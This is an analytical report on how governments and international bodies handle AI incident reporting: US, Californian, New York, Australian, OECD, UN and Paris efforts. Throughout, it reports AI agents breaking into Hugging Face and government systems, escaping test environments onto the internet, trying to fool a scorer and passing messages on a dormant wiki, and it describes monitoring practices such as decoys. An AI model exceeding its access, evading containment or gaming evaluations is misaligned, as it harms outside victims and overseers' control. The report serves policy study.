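The US government has no comparable statute for AI incidents. In October, after Anthropic's models submitted real visa forms, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays accounts from Anadolu Agency and Axios, reports that the task force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The task force did not explain how it would check compliance or punish companies that failed to disclose incidents.

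It then began to design a reporting process. Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of the process, through which developers would notify the government of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Its head, Jay Clayton, confirmed that compulsory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations to the president are due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October.

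A compulsory federal scheme for reporting cyber incidents is further along, but it would require victims to report. Under a 2022 law known as CIRCIA, covered operators of critical infrastructure will have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October, which was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily, and a protection programme can shield what they submit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

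CISA has meanwhile improved its reporting form, which now describes attackers' behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, so that analysts can connect incidents that would otherwise look unrelated. After the July breach, a form like this could have helped connect Hugging Face's log of the attack with OpenAI's records of the agents. But ATT&CK describes what an intruder does, so the form would not have shown that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

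### Ten voluntary practices

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Prepare staff and procedures | Give agents only the access they need; hold drills |
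| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitoring | Plant decoys that reveal an escape; keep logs out of agents' reach |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence<br>6. Stop the activity | Have people check key facts; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Tell affected parties<br>9. Tell the government<br>10. Tell the public | Send timelines and transcripts to the victim's response team |

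Practice 7 addresses a mistake OpenAI made before the breach. OpenAI resumed testing, and a day later the agents were back on the internet. Replaying the agents' earlier behaviour against the repaired system might have revealed another way for them to get online.

Practice 8 goes further than the three laws because it includes notifying the victim, even when the victim was not the agents' final target. It would have covered the four other services whose accounts OpenAI's agents had entered. Under Practice 9, companies first meet any compulsory reporting requirements, then voluntarily send NIST and the NSA details of incidents and near misses. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that Practice 10 calls for public details "as early as feasible", where appropriate, which gives companies much more freedom than a fixed deadline would.

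The practices rely on the agencies' definition of a "control incident", which requires "significant uninstructed actions" but doesn't require harm to an outsider. The July breach clearly fits, because the agents were instructed to do a practice test and they attacked a real company. Some agents had acknowledged in writing that this attack was outside their tasks, which would have weakened any argument by OpenAI's lawyers that OpenAI had told the agents to hack.

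The events in May also fit the definition, or come close, because the agents' unauthorised internet access compromised a control. Even if this was judged too minor to be "significant", it could still count as a near miss, which the agencies define as an event that posed a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. A report under this definition could have warned the government weeks before the breach, but only if OpenAI had recognised the event and chosen to report it.

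"Uninstructed" also excludes some cases, such as when an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in a web page. The agencies treat that action as instructed. This distinction helps engineers, because hidden commands and uninstructed actions need different fixes, but it is harder for victims to apply. Hugging Face could not have applied the definition on 16 July, when it suspected a malicious outsider.

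TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, makes the related complaint that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while none of the victims it lists was doing either when an agent reached them. The criticism is fair with regard to advice, because a hospital or a police department would learn little from the practices about how to prepare. But it gives too little weight to practice 8, which should at least lead the developer to warn such victims promptly.

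Voluntary practices can still have legal consequences. According to National Law Review, they will probably become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, so they might come up in court even though no statute requires them. SB 53 also lets California designate a federal "guidance document" as a substitute for its own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose to comply through the guidance would then break California law by failing to follow it. The October practices probably don't qualify, because they set no deadline for notifying the government, but a later version could. New York's Act has a similar provision, so one federal document could eventually replace both states' reporting rules for any developer that agreed to follow it.

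### Common forms and terms

The two states already ask for the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. One report could therefore serve both states. But the form doesn't require the model's name or the victim's identity, so an official might not realise that two reports described the same event.

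According to ExecutiveGov, participants at NIST's workshop on AI incidents discussed common formats for documenting and reporting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them. They also wanted contracts to specify who must notify whom and what evidence each supplier must keep. A pharmacy chain, for example, could then obtain logs from its chatbot supplier without first having to sue.

NIST's plans for its own guidance show how difficult it will be to classify incidents. The agency may split its main incident guide in two. MeriTalk reports that Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents, while a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. The wrong dose belongs in Part B. The Hugging Face breach belongs in both, because OpenAI would see it as a malfunction of the agents and Hugging Face would see it as a cyberattack. Unless NIST lets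 one report refer to both parts, the developer and the victim could file the same event under different headings. The road map sets no deadlines for this work.

A bill Senator Edward Markey proposed in September would create a separate five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no power to regulate. It would start with the serious cases, so someone else would still need to collect the minor ones.

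### Australia's planned duty

Australia ordered an urgent review after an OpenAI agent got into government systems in June. The government accepted all of the review's 18 recommendations, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which cites The Guardian. One recommendation was to consider requiring companies to notify the authorities of AI security incidents within set periods. Six possible duties for developers include prompt notification, independent testing of models and publishing safety frameworks.

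The government accepted a recommendation only to consider a reporting duty. Piper Alderman describes the November announcement more firmly, as a plan to require rapid notification with significant penalties. No reporting duty from the review appears to be law yet, and the government has not published a definition of the events that would count or a deadline for reporting them.

The scope under discussion is broad and could include improper behaviour by a model as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents. Improper behaviour would probably include what OpenAI's agents did in May, and perhaps the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which neither California's nor the EU's rules clearly cover.

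The review also suggested considering a new criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If Australia created both the offence and the reporting duty, prosecutors could use a company's report as evidence against it. The government could limit that use to reports filed late or dishonestly.

### Reports that companies have filed

Nobody outside these governments seems to know how many incidents developers have reported under the new laws. California can publish its first annual summary in January 2027 at the earliest, and New York in January 2028. Both will contain anonymised totals. If the first Californian summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, the threshold was too high or someone failed to report.

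Companies' direct notices about incidents have become public more often than reports filed under SB 53 or the EU's Code. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the Australian government about its agents, and Anthropic told the State Department and the Philadelphia police. None of these notices shows that the company also filed such a report.

Mitiga's executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Most such incidents probably fell below California's reporting threshold, so even if both totals are right, they don't imply that dozens of reports are missing from the state's files. Each authority could show whether the laws are producing any reports by publishing a monthly count without company names.

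### How high to set the threshold

High thresholds leave out incidents such as the false police tip and the use of a German wiki as a message board by OpenAI's agents. Hennis compares the wiki case with the EU's four results and finds that none clearly applies, since posts on a dormant wiki are hardly serious harm to property. Yet OpenAI said in September that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand". It had therefore come to see the event as worth disclosing, even though the law probably didn't require it to report it.

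California has a partial remedy, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A careful assessment at OpenAI in June might have covered agents with unauthorised internet access, but a quarterly summary could have reached the state after the breach.

Those who favour high thresholds worry about volume. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded their bounds, and most of these were presumably trivial. The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing for this reason, while GovAI wants to make them reportable. A hypothetical authority with five analysts, each able to read four reports a day for 220 days, shows what is at stake. They can read 4,400 reports a year:

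| Rule | Reports received | Important warnings among them | Warnings that the analysts read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every breach of an agent's limits | 20,000 | 100 | 22, if they choose reports at random |
| Near misses above a moderate threshold | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Serious harm only | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Every breach, with software choosing what to read first | 20,000 | 100 | 70, if the software ranks 70 of them in the top 4,400 |

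With these numbers, the moderate threshold works better than either extreme unless the authority can sort its reports well. The volume of reports is therefore a good reason to avoid collecting 20,000 long, unsorted documents, but only a weak reason to delay reporting until someone is hurt. A common classification would help with sorting, since software can rank reports more easily if every company describes an agent's access in the same terms.

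The kind of event that triggers a report matters, as well as how severe it must be. Injury and financial loss are often hard to establish until long after an event, when a warning is much less useful, but an agent's use of a stranger's password is visible in a log the same day. A law could require a short notice within 72 hours whenever an agent enters a system that the agent's operator has no permission to use, and a full report only if the authority asks for one. That rule would exclude thousands of failed commands inside a developer's own test environment. It would have covered the agents' two uses of exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. SAFE's draft would have covered them too, but it doesn't have the force of law.

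## Common reporting formats across countries

National reporting laws differ in how they define an incident and how soon they require a report, so officials in two countries can struggle to match their reports of the same event. International formats could help. The one developers already use is the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a public questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks.

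The G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. According to a UK government summary (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD decided to ask the organisations themselves how they apply it.

### What the questionnaire covers

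According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's 11 actions and deal with practices and policies, including those for reporting incidents and sharing information. In the first version, launched in February 2025, organisations wrote narrative answers in seven sections, as UDLAP, a Mexican university, describes. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists the subjects:

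- identifying risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- content authentication, meaning ways to show where an image or text came from
- research on AI safety
- advancing human and global interests

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The new version has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. In the pharmacy case, these would be the company that trained the model, the firm that built the chatbot and the pharmacy chain. This is an improvement because the chain does not know how the model was trained. Organisations can also point to entries in an OECD catalogue of tools, which makes it easier to see when two organisations use the same tool.

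### Who has answered

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They come from a very mixed group that includes OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea, each of which has reported twice.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's six members have taken part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years, and Amazon reported in 2025. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Google among the first respondents. Meta and xAI are not on the list.

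More than 50 organisations promised in May to complete the new version. Fewer than half had a 2026 report on the list six months later. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those without one. They can still submit one because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

### What the OECD's analysis found

The OECD analysed the first round in September 2025. According to Zawya's summary, leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated evaluation methods.

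That finding is weaker than it sounds, because "increasingly" implies a comparison over time. This was the first round, so the analysis had to rely on what organisations wrote about their own progress. The sample was also small. The OECD described 20 participants, from large technology companies to small advisory and educational bodies. It later said the analysis covered 25 reports, but 20 is more likely, because five of the 25 reports from 2025 are dated after the analysis came out.

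The next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. It should be able to measure change better because at least 15 organisations have now reported in both years. But the questionnaire changed between the two rounds, so organisations might write more about agents in 2026 only because the OECD started asking about them.

### What a common form adds to system cards

A system card describes one model, and the developer chooses what it covers. If the card doesn't mention incident reporting, a reader can't tell whether the company has no procedure or just didn't think it belonged in the card. A common questionnaire makes a missing answer much easier to notice, because competitors have answered the same question on the same website.

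The questionnaire also covers the organisation as a whole, including procedures that stay in place when one model replaces another. It reaches deployers such as RATP, the Paris transport operator, which would have no reason to publish a system card. It may also be useful to the people who fill it in. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications mentions that participants reported several internal benefits.

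Those benefits have limits. OpenAI completed its first report in April 2025 but still missed the warnings of May 2026.

### Two answers to one question

Free-form answers are hard to compare, even when both are honest. The table gives invented answers from two fictional developers to a question about how they handle incidents:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Any event that could affect users' trust | Any action by an agent on a system it has no permission to use |
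| Who responds | A dedicated team | The manager on call, within an hour of an alert |
| Notice to outsiders | Partners, where appropriate | The affected party, after a median of six days |
| Incidents in the past year | Not mentioned | Four |

Developers A and B both answered the question, but only B gave a number. This makes B look worse, although A could have had no incidents or 40. A's definition might also cover a chatbot giving a wrong dose, which B's excludes, so the totals wouldn't be comparable even if A published its total. If a journalist reported B's four incidents, B's lawyers would probably suggest using A's wording the following year.

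A few fixed fields would solve much of this. The OECD could ask every model developer how many times in the past year an agent entered an outsider's system without permission, and what the median number of days was between discovering the intrusion and notifying the victim. Developers could keep their narrative answers for everything else.

The OECD says it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them, and that taking part doesn't certify compliance with the code. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential information. That is sensible for a public website, but it excludes much of the technical detail another developer would need to prevent a similar failure.

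The framework also doesn't require anyone to report an event. OpenAI's 2026 report is listed under the third quarter, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but OpenAI could describe its incident procedures in full without mentioning the breach. Anthropic's is listed under the second quarter, before it began reviewing its old transcripts. If those labels show when each company wrote its answers, the reports describe OpenAI during or after its worst known incident and Anthropic before it had found most of its incidents.

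### The September declaration

In the autumn, governments began to ask for shared reports of actual events. On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration at the United Nations, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first signatories come from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

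The declaration asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and strengthen transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

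The declaration has only six words on shared reporting. It doesn't define a serious incident or specify who would receive the reports. It also creates no UN agency and no binding rules, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out.

The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France and ten other countries joined later, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier development, still had not.

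### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

Countries continued to press for faster reports in October. Ng (2026), in *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*, describes a closed-door meeting in Singapore where several countries asked OpenAI and Anthropic for greater transparency. On 28 October, Finland and Norway held an online meeting for 22 countries and the European Commission, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents.

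CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* describes a plan for the pilot. Interested countries would first agree on "a common set of incident categories and information to be shared". They would then work out how to collect and exchange reports securely. Participation would be voluntary, and they would consider a wider framework only after testing the arrangement.

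Wong's most useful idea is that governments and businesses that use frontier models could contribute reports too. He observed that most information about the models' safety comes from their developers, although these users also encounter serious failures and near misses. Existing laws may not require anyone to report these cases. A pharmacy chain, for example, could report the near miss in which the father checked the packet in time.

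This depends on the user noticing something. Hugging Face found the July intrusion itself, but the Australian government learned about the break-in to its health portal from an email OpenAI sent months later. A pilot without developers would probably collect many reports of visible mistakes but miss the intrusions that are hardest to notice.

### What the Paris call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and developers together in Paris on 9 November. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that there were about 50 participants, including the US Treasury Secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD (*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). The meeting ended with the Paris call for AI safety and security.

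The Canadian and Dutch government websites list different signatories to the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but omits the civil society groups and one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the list is still changing.

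Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, so the developer and the victim in the July breach signed the same text. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary attended. Google and Meta did not sign either.

The text opens its third part with a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The more specific wording varies a lot in strength:

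| Subject | Who makes the promise | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Results of model evaluations | All signatories | They "agree to publish" non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | They "commit to disclose" them |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | They "commit to offer" them |
| Common incident classification | All signatories | They "recognize the value of" strengthening existing arrangements to align on one |
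| Timely information on serious incidents | All signatories | They "recognize the value of" strengthening existing arrangements to share it |
| An international cooperation mechanism | All signatories | They recognise the value of exploring whether one would help |

The promises on incidents are the weakest in the table. ABC Color reports that the signatories committed to strengthening incident notification and will study a new mechanism, but the text itself is somewhat less firm.

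The call's scope is stronger than the wording of its commitments. It covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "material precursor signals of serious harm", shared among companies, among governments, or between the two. The July breach clearly falls within that scope, and the agents' unauthorised internet access in May looks like a precursor. But the call sets no deadline and names no recipient, so if it had been in force in May, OpenAI could have said nothing without clearly breaking a promise.

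Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a broader criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* He did not object to the content of the call, but argued that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. Outsiders can check the commitment to publish evaluations by seeing whether the promised repository exists, but they have no way to check a promise to recognise the value of something.

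### A small pilot or an international institution

Wong argued against building an "elaborate new international architecture" from the start. A pilot needs no treaty, and countries with different laws can join without changing them. It can also reveal bad categories while they are still easy to replace.

That last advantage could be large. Suppose staff in each country put an incident in the intended category nine times out of ten, and their mistakes are independent. Five countries would all get the category right 59% of the time, but 22 countries, the number that attended the October meeting, would all do so only about 10% of the time. A pilot could measure how consistently countries classify incidents before anyone sent in a new report. Each country's staff could classify the same 30 known incidents, including the Hugging Face breach and the false police tip, then compare their answers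 and rewrite the categories that led to disagreement.

An institution could avoid part of the problem by having one team classify every report. Its supporters, though, mainly want it for verification. Countries in a voluntary pilot would have to accept whatever a developer told them, whereas an institution with treaty powers could demand logs or send inspectors. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to explore such a body, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The institution could also convene governments when a dangerous capability appeared, before any incident occurred.

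A treaty binds only the states that join it, so if the United States and China stayed out, inspectors would have no right to enter most of the companies they needed to inspect. Their absence would limit a pilot less, because the pilot could still collect reports from users and victims in participating countries, and American developers could contribute voluntarily.

The choice therefore depends partly on why developers report late. If the main cause is that they lack a clear form and an address to send it to, a pilot could fix it within months. OpenAI's notice to Australia, which it sent to a public mailbox, partly fits that explanation. If developers are holding back because reports hurt them, better categories won't help much, and only a body with legal powers could.

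Wong treats the two as compatible. His government signed the September declaration, which included a request to explore an institution. CNA's *‘No boom is forever’* reports that on 8 October he said international safeguards should ideally come about, perhaps under the UN, "but that will take time". Starting with the pilot seems right, as long as governments don't use it to delay the harder negotiation.

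The pilot does not appear to have begun. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reported that Finland and Norway expected expert talks to follow the October meeting, with no timetable. By early December, no government seemed to have announced a start date, participants or draft categories.

The Paris call could make the first step harder. Its signatories also want to align on incident classification, but Singapore is not among them. At least seven of the nine governments on the Dutch list have also endorsed the September declaration, so they could insist on one set of categories for both efforts. If they don't, two groups of countries may each write their own categories.
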